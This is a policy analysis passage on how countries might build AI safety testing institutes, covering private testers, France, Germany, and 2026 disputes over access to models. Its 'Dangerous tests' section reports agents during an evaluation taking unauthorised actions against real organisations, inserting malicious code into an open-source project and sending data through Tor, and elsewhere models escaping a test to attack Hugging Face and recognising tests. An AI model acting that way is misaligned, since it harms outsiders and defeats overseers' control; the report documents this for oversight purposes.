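A government can also leave the testing to private organisations and check their work. American states have moved furthest towards this. In September 2026 California passed a law under which a state agency will approve "independent verification organizations", private bodies that show they have the expertise, independence and methods to evaluate AI. Developers do not have to use them. Connecticut has created a pilot for up to five such organisations. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would have the American centre license such organisations.

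Private testing costs taxpayers little if developers pay for it, and private testers can specialise. METR concentrates on whether models could copy themselves and act without human control, and Apollo Research on whether they deceive. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that he doubted any single outside evaluator could set global standards. His doubt applies equally to plans for one dominant public institute.

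Whoever pays a tester has influence over it. Kalkar and colleagues describe two usual arrangements, in which the developer either invites an evaluator in or commissions and pays for the evaluation. The developer sets the terms in both. Kalkar and her co-authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a stake in this market, though here they are criticising it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like access, but there are already disputes over what the evaluators may publish. Stein and colleagues recommended funding both public institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees, which would make testers less dependent on any one company.

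Overseeing private testers also takes expertise, because an official who has never run an evaluation will struggle to tell a careful tester from a lenient one. The radio-device system runs with fewer than 30 public staff, but it deals with mature products and standard tests, and AI testing is far less settled. Private testers would also lack a government's secret information, and Geoffrey Irving's experience at the British institute suggests that foreign governments would take less notice of their findings. A small country could still sensibly buy most of its routine tests from private firms if it kept a few experts of its own to choose the firms and read the results.

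### Joining up agencies that already exist

France took a cheaper approach than Britain. On 31 January 2025 it inaugurated the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which has no separate legal identity and brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. According to LNE (2025), it had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language or images or control robots.

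The arrangement avoids a long search for staff and the cost of a new headquarters. It also puts testers in touch with people who defend government networks. But all four bodies have other work and their own leaders, so it may be hard to move 20 people onto a new model in the week it appears. LNE's long record is also less relevant than it looks. Much of it must predate today's general-purpose models, and testing a translation system takes different skills from watching an agent attack a network for 15 hours.

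Supporters of an institute in every country can fairly cite France's INESIA in support of their view. It is a government-backed technical body, and France belongs to the Network alongside countries that built new institutions. INESIA shows that a national institute need not start as a second AISI. But this approach depends on having strong agencies to bring together, and a country without them would have little to coordinate.

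### Dangerous tests

Even a well-funded tester can cause harm. An incident at AISI in July 2026 began as a routine comparison of two simulated networks. The institute ran seven models through a hacking challenge 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

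That means something went wrong in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five. The runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, which included the attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI could not tell how far the agents believed they were still in a test.

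The activity started on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert. AISI acknowledged that it had not told the agents to stay away from real people, and that some of its instructions wrongly led them to think the task had no permitted solution. It also acknowledged that it had relied for too long on an old judgement about the risk of internet access as models improved. Faulty instructions do not fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

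AISI has since said that staff must justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It is also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR. A new institute could adopt these measures from its first day, but it would find it harder to copy the security team that spotted the traffic and isolated the machines quickly. An institute of 15 people might have nobody watching its network on a Saturday, the day this activity began. Experience does not prevent setup errors, as the mistake in Zero Energy showed four months later.

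This is a strong argument against letting every new institute run the most dangerous tests, but a weaker argument that private testers or developers would be safer. CEPA reports that OpenAI's own cybersecurity models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. AISI could switch off developers' filters only because the developers trusted it as a tester, and a new institute is unlikely to get that permission soon. Open-weight models are a more immediate concern, since anyone can remove their safeguards and connect them to the internet. A new institute can lower the risk by testing them on isolated machines, and AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

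## The middle course: original research and a few chosen evaluations

Geoffrey Irving's advice to new institutes falls between having a full institute in every country and having a handful of large ones. On 29 June 2026, three weeks after Germany approved its institute, the podcast host Tom Reed asked him whether every country should have one and how many the world needed. Both had worked at AISI, where Reed worked mostly on testing models before release.

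Irving had no confident view, but he told 80,000 Hours that more institutes were probably good "on the margin", which leaves open whether a hundredth would help. He also didn't want governments to duplicate each other's work too much. He often advises other institutes to do some research of their own, to build technical capacity, but probably not to try to evaluate models for every risk, which AISI comes close to doing. He also advises them to be ready to work with other governments, so that policymakers get one integrated account of the evidence from all the institutes and nonprofits. He expected this to help every government learn more, sooner, to the extent that the collaboration worked.

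Irving gave this advice in a short answer during a two-hour interview. He gave no staff numbers, no rule for choosing evaluations and no example of an institute that had followed the advice. He had already left AISI, so he had no job there to protect, but his advice would leave AISI as the main institute running the full range of evaluations.

### Why research comes first

An evaluation result depends on many choices that a short summary leaves out, such as the wording of the prompts or the strength of the opponent. People who have run experiments have seen such choices change a result, so they know what to ask about someone else's test. Three stories Irving told in the interview illustrate this knowledge, though he told them for other purposes.

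Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot that was fairly good at answering factual questions without saying anything racist. The team then trained it to write poetry as well. It still answered questions properly, but it would readily write racist poems. It would have passed a safeguard test made up only of questions. If someone with that experience read in a foreign report that a model refuses dangerous requests, they would ask whether the testers had also tried poems, computer code and other languages.

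The second story is about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. During its development, one version seemed to be superhuman when it played against itself and earlier versions, but a human player then beat it easily. Its rating had depended on its opponents as much as on its skill. Similarly, when a model breaks into a simulated network that nobody is defending, its success may reflect the lack of defenders as much as the model's skill.

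In the third, Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes at OpenAI to test debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems, on human volunteers. Two people argued about a physics problem in front of a judge who did not know the answer. Barnes found and fixed several flaws in the rules, then got stuck on another. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it, and the judge had no reason to reject it. Irving said this problem is easy to describe in theory now, but was first discovered through the experiments.

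These stories come from leading laboratories, so they don't show how much judgement a small public institute would gain from more modest research. But they make it plausible that reading reports is not enough. The flaw Barnes found was not visible in the proposal for the method, and finding it took several rounds of experiments.

A small institute can do some of this research without access to secret models. Irving said that some recent papers on how models acquire a consistent character used only open models at small scale. A paper by David Africa at AISI found that training a model to behave consistently can accidentally make its written reasoning harder to follow, and a separate paper found that lighter training avoided the problem. This matters when judging safety claims because developers monitor their models partly by reading that reasoning. An institute that had repeated the experiment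 on an open-weight model would know to ask a developer how training had affected the reasoning the developer monitors.

Some research also benefits the country that does it, whether or not other governments cooperate. Irving said any government can work alone on defences against biological and cyber attacks, and possibly against AI persuasion.

Bitkom gives another reason to do research. It argues that AISI's many contributions to leading AI conferences and its study in the journal Science, together with practical skill, persuade developers to share unreleased models voluntarily. It also thinks that good research attracts good staff. But AISI is Bitkom's only example, and it had other advantages. It started early, had a large budget, and had the prime minister of the time personally help recruit its first leading scientists. A new institute could publish equally good papers and still get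 less access.

### What smaller institutes have produced

Several smaller institutes have produced work that needed no access to unreleased models. Japan's institute published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* and *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* in September 2024, seven months after it opened. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) Late that year, the Singapore government's media and technology agency, which works with the country's institute, ran a red teaming challenge in which specialists from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, in English and in their own languages. In 2025 Singapore also hosted the meeting that led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

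South Korea's institute took part in a joint testing exercise that included Korean among its languages. Canada funds university researchers through CIFAR, a research organisation, as part of its institute's programme. Australia's institute opened only this year, so it is too early to judge it by its publications.

The Singapore challenge is the best support for Irving's advice, because a British tester would have struggled to do the same work. The Japanese guides are useful to companies and other testers, but writing a guide takes less experimental skill than discovering that a test is wrong. Canada's grants may build expertise in universities more than in the institute, and officials would then need to know which researchers to consult. Better evidence that research improves judgement would be a case where a small institute found a mistake in a large institute's evaluation and the large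 one corrected it.

### Why not test everything

The case against full coverage rests on time as well as the cost of building tests like Zero Energy. An institute that promises to test every leading model for every risk has to schedule its work around developers' release dates. Its staff would put off research whenever a new model appeared, and new models have appeared so often in 2026 that the staff might never get back to it.

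The advice also relies heavily on at least one other institute to test for the risks that the small one skips, share its results in enough detail to be useful, and keep doing so. Britain's AISI is the obvious candidate, now that the American centre no longer publishes its research. Irving's advice can't be a rule for everyone, because if AISI followed it too, nobody would be left to do the broad testing that the others rely on.

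A government that is still building its institute depends on partners even more. Pralle and colleagues expect Germany to rely substantially on what foreign institutes will share until its own is fully built. Selective evaluation would make part of that dependence permanent. Relying on partners is reasonable for tests that would give the same result in any country, but harder to justify for tests that involve a country's own secrets.

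### An illustrative institute with 25 technical staff

An imaginary country has its own language, a decent cybersecurity agency and an institute with 25 technical staff, about a quarter as many as AISI has. The institute's staff time is split into the equivalent of ten people doing research, ten doing evaluations and five reading other people's results.

The institute then has to choose its evaluations. It can start with the four audit conditions from Stein and colleagues' study: uncertain risks, serious harm to outsiders, expensive checks and sensitive information. It also asks how much an evaluation's result depends on local conditions, and whether someone else already covers the risk. The ratings below are illustrative too.

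| Possible evaluation | Audit conditions met | Local relevance | Who else covers it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents attacking a copy of the country's benefits system | all four | high | nobody, because the design is secret | run it with 7 staff |
| Dangerous requests in the national language | uncertain risk, serious harm | high | nobody | run it with 3 staff |
| Help with biological weapons, in English | all four | low | a large partner institute | read the partner's results |
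| AI agents attacking a typical company network | all four | low | a large partner institute | read the partner's results |
| Bias in recruitment software | serious harm, in some cases | medium | the labour regulator | leave it to the regulator |

The audit conditions help decide whether a public body should run a test itself or could leave it to a private firm, but they are little help in deciding which country's public body should run it. The biological test meets all four conditions, yet this institute is right to skip it while a capable partner runs it and shares the results. The language test meets only two, but nobody else will run it. Because it costs little and requires little secret information, the institute could write the questions and pay a university to do most of the testing.

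Even this short list would strain the institute's staff. Stein and colleagues allowed for up to a dozen testers for a single threat, but the benefits system gets seven. The cybersecurity agency would have to lend some people, or the institute would have to test only part of the system. A third evaluation would leave an average of three or four people on each, so it makes sense only if it is small or one of the others has finished.

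The researchers and testers should share the work of reading results, so that the people who judge a foreign report have recently run experiments themselves. When the partner reports that a model has passed a hacking test, they would check how the partner set up the test. They could also repeat a small part of it on an open-weight model to see whether they get a similar result. They would then tell ministers what the finding means for the country's own systems.

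The plan would break down quickly if the partner stopped sharing its biological results. To produce them itself, the institute would need a full team of a dozen, which would take all ten evaluators and two of the researchers. It should therefore decide in advance which of its own tests it would give up.

### Germany's choice of mandate

Germany is now making these choices. Its National Security Council approved a national AI safety institute in June 2026, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted leading experts who could quickly test new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. Pralle and colleagues think the council's decision referred mainly to cybersecurity.

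Bitkom wants the institute to study only how frontier models affect Germany's national security and sovereignty, mainly through hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and mass manipulation. It would leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other bodies. Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want a much wider remit, which would add privacy, ethical questions, human oversight of AI, and how employers, hospitals, the police and other public bodies use AI.

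Bitkom's proposed mandate is narrow in subject, but it still amounts to a plan for a second AISI. With a dozen testers for each of the four threats, the institute would need 48 people, plus more for the research on safeguards that Bitkom also wants. The €75 million a year Bitkom asks for might well cover that. But Bitkom wants the government to release the money in stages, as the institute recruits top people, so the institute would be small for some time even if Bitkom got everything it asked for. The institute would have to decide which threat to take first, and Bitkom doesn't rank them.

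The DFKI researchers have a good argument on local relevance. A British institute is unlikely to check software that ranks applicants for German jobs, and far more Germans will encounter such software than will face an AI-designed weapon. Bitkom also represents companies that sell AI to employers and hospitals, and those companies may prefer a public tester to stay out of these markets. But Germany already has supervisors for much of this AI. In July the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) said it would supervise AI in product sectors without an existing regulator and coordinate the other regulators. The financial regulator and the states' media authorities keep their own sectors.

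On balance, Bitkom's list is the better starting point, but the institute should begin with only part of it. Hacking tests against copies of German infrastructure would be a good first choice, because no foreign institute has the secret information these tests require. Tests of political persuasion in German might be a good second, since results from English speakers may not carry over to German voters. Germany could rely at first on British results for biological weapons and loss of control. The institute could still help the DFKI researchers' cause by giving testing methods to the regulators who supervise hospitals and employers.

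Pralle and colleagues also argue that the institute should look beyond the general-purpose models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk. Genome language models, for example, are specialised systems that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A small institute could specialise in models that other testers overlook. But Pralle and colleagues warn that defining frontier AI too broadly could overextend the institute.

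### Overlap in Germany

dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* describes how the two agencies at the institute's core divide its work. The Federal Office for Information Security takes "security", which covers attacks and misuse. The Federal Network Agency takes "safety", which covers unintended faults, such as a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late or a medical system that misses a tumour.

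This division fits ordinary products better than frontier models. An AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a real company is both an unintended fault and a security problem, and dpa-AFX notes that the boundary is not always clear. Help with biological weapons counts as misuse, so a cybersecurity agency would presumably handle it. The safety examples are closer to the DFKI researchers' concerns than to Bitkom's.

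Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should give the two agencies only general findings and withhold confidential information about particular developers that could be used for enforcement. This would reassure developers but is hard to arrange while the same agencies supply the institute's core. The European AI Office's evaluations also overlap with the institute's work. Wählisch wants Germany to decide from the start which evaluations the institute will run itself, when it will support another agency, and who must act on its findings.

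### Where the German institute stands now

The institute formally started work in Berlin on 31 August 2026 under the name AISI Deutschland. According to the official announcement, its tasks are to assess the opportunities and risks of AI models, strengthen Germany's resilience, advise the government and work with foreign partners on common standards. The tasks dpa-AFX reported did not include original research, the first thing Irving recommends.

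Politicians have continued to add to the list. In late September Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in the digital ministry, told parliament that the institute should not be a classic public authority and should be able to help and fend off threats, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). The institute had no head at that point. On 13 November parliament debated a motion from the Greens to develop it into a capable, independent testing body, then sent the motion to committee, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026).

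In late October the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The Federal Office for Information Security was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model itself, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, which draws on the government's answers to parliament. The €250 million in that article's headline is the ceiling for an AI platform services contract, not the institute's budget.

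The government also said it planned no separate report on the overall risks of generative AI. That is hard to reconcile with Bitkom's proposal that the institute regularly brief ministries on frontier models, though a confidential briefing would not need a public report. Building up the institute in stages is sensible and gives Germany time to choose a few tests well. But new debates could add tasks faster than the institute can hire people to do them.

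### Where the middle course could fail

A small institute might do both research and evaluations badly. Ten researchers could spread themselves over five topics, while ten testers could produce results too weak to use. Senior staff are especially hard to hire. Irving said that even AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than experienced researchers. Bitkom proposes starting with a technical head of international standing, who can then attract a founding team. This might work for Germany, but there are not enough such people for every country.

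Irving expects that a few people working on one area of theory at his new organisation, Resolution, can achieve a lot if they have a small critical mass. That seems reasonable for theory, which needs little equipment, but less so for hacking tests, which need secure computers and people to watch them. An institute with ten technical staff, divided in the same proportions as the imaginary one, would have four people for evaluations. It should probably run one modest test and put the rest of its effort into research and reading.

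Research can also drift away from what the government needs. Scientists build their reputations on papers that impress other scientists, while a minister may need a routine answer about the hospital network within days. Bitkom wants the institute both to publish at leading conferences and to provide assessments that ministries can use, but the two tasks will sometimes compete for the same staff. Wählisch fears technically impressive research that changes nothing. He would judge the institute by whether a company altered a model, an authority prevented an incident or other testers adopted its tools.

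Those are good measures for evaluations, but they could be too strict for research meant mainly to train the staff's judgement. An institute may still learn from a failed experiment how to spot the same fault in a foreign report. It would be fairer to tie most research projects to a test that the institute runs or relies on, and to let the scientists choose the rest.

The most serious objection is that if ten institutes each run two or three evaluations and assume that a partner covers the rest, some risks could go untested without anyone noticing. Institutes also tend to respond to the same news. Mythos made hacking a priority in Berlin, although hacking is already one of AISI's strengths, and a ministry that has just read about a cyberattack is unlikely to ask for work on a neglected risk.

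Each institute could reduce this danger by publishing a list of the risks it does not test. For each risk, the list would include the partner whose results the institute uses and the date of the latest result. It would take very little work to produce. If a small institute had no partner to list for loss of control, or if the latest result was for a model two generations old, its government would know that it had no current evidence on that risk.

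## Whether a new institute can get models to test

The middle course assumes that an institute can get the models it chooses to test. Open-weight models and those already on sale are easy to get. Testing a closed frontier model before its release requires the developer's consent, and in 2026 it became clear that it could also require the US government's consent.

An institute without access to unreleased models can still do much of the work that justifies having many institutes, such as checking how a released model answers in Malay. But it cannot warn its government about a dangerous model before attackers can use it. If most new institutes lack early access, early warnings will come from one or two large testers, however many institutes open. If developers would give any competent new institute early access, the case for more institutes is much stronger, because each could look for the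 faults that matter most to its own country while the developer still had time to fix them.

### What testers can find at each level of access

Access to models varies in depth and in timing. The term "pre-release access" refers only to timing, so a tester who has it may still see very little of how a model works.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
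| Public interface | the version customers use | whether safeguards hold; behaviour in local languages | abilities behind the model's refusals |
| Interface with safeguards reduced | a version that refuses less | what the model could do for someone who got past its protections | the training, and the causes of the behaviour |
| Pre-release access | either kind of interface, before launch | faults that the developer can still fix | any changes the developer makes before launch |
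| Internal details | weights, source code, internal state, training records | signs that the model recognises tests; test questions in the training data | much less, given time and expertise |

Testers can run many safeguard tests through a public interface, since these concern the protections that customers meet. In May The New York Times reported that a team at AISI had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. But if a chatbot refuses to explain how to make anthrax, that is little evidence of whether it could. To find out, testers need a version with the filters off.

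AISI studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. From outside, a model that behaves well because it has recognised the test looks the same as one that always behaves well. Testers who can inspect the model's internal state have a better chance of telling them apart. Even AISI does not learn how companies train their leading models, so a new institute is unlikely to.

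The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the most detailed official list of what a tester might need. It lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, the means to inspect and modify the system's state during use, and everything the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed and make the developer turn off logging. Both powers matter because a slow connection can ruin a long test of an AI agent, and a developer that logs every prompt can read the tester's questions. For example, a German official who tested an attack on a copy of the power grid would reveal the grid's weaknesses to an American company that kept logs.

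### From April to the September dispute

AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview in April best shows the value of early access. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its results on the model's hacking ability within six days of Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, while Anthropic was still keeping the model from the public, the British government sent business leaders an open letter about the risks and what to do about them (Farrell, 2026, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*).

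The US government soon showed that it could cut off such access. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide within hours. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider shift towards ad hoc government control.

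A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI was also using Mythos 5 in the July runs that went wrong.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards for approved partners only, IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports. All of the partners were American. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time AISI had missed a major model before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no reason for the decision. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute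 tests*, the company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Limiting the release to American partners doesn't fully explain AISI's exclusion, because Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after an American review, and AISI could still test that model, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

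AISI kept its access to other developers' models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release on 3 September. Its director, Henry de Zoete, cited that test in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 and said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States did. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his argument that AISI could still test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps".

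This is a fair defence as far as capability goes. If two companies' best models have similar hacking skills, testing one reveals a good deal about the threat from both. But each company builds its own safeguards, so what AISI learned about GPT-6 Astra could not show whether the relaxed protections on Mythos 5.1 would hold.

The dispute widened on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing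 the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". That appears inconsistent with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra three weeks before, unless American testers had already finished with it.

Washington was asking for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay can remove most of the value of early access. The executive order of 2 June allows the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners get a model. If a review took all 30 days and the developer launched the model immediately afterwards, AISI would start testing on launch day, at the same time as everyone else.

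### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. Those 17 days are the time between the two newspaper reports, and by then AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days. Narayan's announcement also leaves some doubt about how much access returned, because Google makes Gemini and the reports of the White House request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that OpenAI is cooperating. Anthropic's position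 is less clear, partly because the British government declines to give a running commentary on which models AISI tests, as Narayan told Parliament in January (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Observers disagreed about what to expect next. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said in September that any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The Next Web raised the possibility that Anthropic had made a one-off decision about one model. The October reversal is some evidence against McBride's view, but Washington had also reversed itself in June and then imposed a new restriction within three months. According to The Indian Express, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence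 of any outcome."

### The EU's power to demand access

Britain has to ask developers for models, whereas the EU can demand them. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the company's information is not enough to judge whether it complies with the law. The office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer that obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

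The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and it started with written questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq said companies should expect evaluations of the models themselves, so the power to demand access remains largely untried.

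The EU's legal power to demand a model may also come too late to give early warning. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. On that reading, the EU could not have demanded GPT-6 Astra in August, while AISI could get it by asking. Even after launch, the EU might be unable to demand a model sold only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was at first.

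In an emergency, the Commission can act sooner by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law. It could stop a launch without having tested the model, but it would then need evidence from another source.

None of this gives the national institutes in Berlin or Paris a right of access to models, because the power belongs to the Commission. Their specialists might take part as independent experts. However, the Commission must take into account any contract an expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months, which could count against people from an institute with its own testing agreement. The AI Office could use the help, since it began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. So far no government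 has both Britain's technical expertise and the EU's legal power, and Farrell argued in April that Europe should combine them.

### ENISA's wait for Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, negotiated for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic offered it access in late May. The offer came through Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair security flaws, and covered defensive use only, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. Months of argument over the type and scope of access followed, and the American restrictions in June complicated the talks. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

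ENISA therefore began work about five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, whereas AISI had published results in six days. ENISA's tests may still be useful for protecting European networks, but they could not give the kind of warning British companies received in April. How much ENISA can find out is also unclear, because neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration ENISA received.

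ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release but waited months for Anthropic's model. Its legal backing was the same in both cases, so the developer's attitude probably mattered more than the law. Political pressure may have helped with Anthropic. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and the AI Office gained its powers in August. The Commission has not said whether either made a difference. A small country outside the EU could apply far less pressure.

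### Testing through a partner

An institute that cannot get a model might ask another institute to test the model. At the end of November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Some countries will probably accept the offer. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that after the Mythos tests in April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries were extremely interested in working with Britain.

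Malaysia's institute could, for example, write 500 dangerous requests in Malay and send them to Britain's AISI, which could run them on an unreleased model and send back a summary of the answers. The developer would have to support only one team of testers, and Malaysia would learn before launch whether the safeguards worked in its own language. The developer would have to agree to the arrangement, and the US government might have to as well. If AISI couldn't get a model, Malaysia would get no results either. In September, a country that relied on AISI to test Anthropic's newest model would have received nothing.

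The American centre is the other obvious partner. Five leading developers give it models before release, but The Next Web describes that arrangement as voluntary and without a legal basis. Even the US government's testers, who have far more political backing than any other country's, depend on the goodwill of companies.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

Once an institute has downloaded an open-weight model, neither the developer nor a foreign government can take it back. Open-weight models also give testers most of what the deepest level of access includes. Testers can remove the safeguards, examine the model's internal state and keep their test questions private, though they usually lack a full account of how the model was trained.

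The best open-weight models are currently several months behind the best closed ones. This hardly matters for much research. An institute can use last spring's model to study how training affects a model's written reasoning, for example. But an institute with only open-weight models can't give early warning about the frontier. It could not have measured what Mythos Preview could do in April. It would have had to wait for an open-weight model with similar skills, and criminals could have downloaded that model on the same day.

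These institutes can also warn governments about open-weight models. Once AISI reports a dangerous ability in a closed model, other institutes can expect it in an open-weight model some months later and prepare a test. A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model after release, so governments need to know quickly whether it has the ability and how easily users can remove its safeguards. A small institute can help with this testing without anybody's permission, as long as developers keep publishing their weights. The Decoder points out that Europe relies on American and Chinese models whose developers have close ties to their home governments, and either government could discourage open releases.

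### A small country's prospects

A government opening an institute now should plan on having no early access to closed American models for the first few years. AISI had more money, a longer record and closer ties to Washington than any newcomer will have, and it still lost access to an important model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise even AISI to depend less on pre-release tests and do more research in neglected areas, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. A new institute could start with research in those areas.

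A new institute might still get some models to test. The refusals in 2026 came mostly from one company, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to both AISI and ENISA. A developer might also agree more readily to a small request, such as a week of safeguard tests in Malay before a launch in Malaysia, which might spare the company an embarrassment. It would be a mistake to found an institute on the hope of such access, but asking for it takes little effort.

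A legal right of access would put institutes in a stronger position. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called for a regulator that could compel developers to hand over models for testing and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such a law works only if developers want to sell in the country. They would hesitate to leave the British market, but might launch later in a country of five million people. The law also could not override an American prohibition. If Britain had had such a law in June, Anthropic could have faced a British order to share Mythos 5 and an American order not to.

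A standing agreement with the United States would deal with that conflict. It could name the institutes that may receive unreleased models and limit how long American testers have them first. But developers could still refuse, and the US administration, which changed course twice between June and October, could withdraw from the agreement. Britain or the EU would need both a law and an agreement to be reasonably sure of getting models.

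Most small countries are unlikely to get either, so their best chance is probably a clause in a British or European agreement that allows tests on their behalf. The most encouraging evidence for a government deciding whether to found an institute would be that developers regularly give unreleased models to national institutes with neither Britain's budget nor America's political power.

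## Whether testing the same model in several countries adds knowledge

Each extra institute that tests a new model adds to the developer's burden. The extra testing is worthwhile only if it reveals something that isn't in AISI's report.

Repeating a test is mostly wasteful when a second institute asks the same model the same questions in the same language, with the same software. One repeat can catch a mistake, but a fifth probably won't. Repetition is more useful when the second institute could plausibly get a different result because it writes its own prompts, works in another language or grades the answers differently. If the results differ, the institutes can look for the cause, and if they match, the finding deserves more confidence.

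In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that sharing research plans and early results would spare institutes unnecessary duplication. But she also warns that duplication can be important in a young field, and that avoiding it completely could produce a research "monoculture", in which everyone depends on a single line of work. This is a real danger for the middle course. If AISI's test for biological weapons knowledge had a blind spot, and every small institute had skipped the subject because AISI covered it, nobody would be in a position to notice. Thurnherr mentions the danger only briefly and leaves its likelihood to future research.

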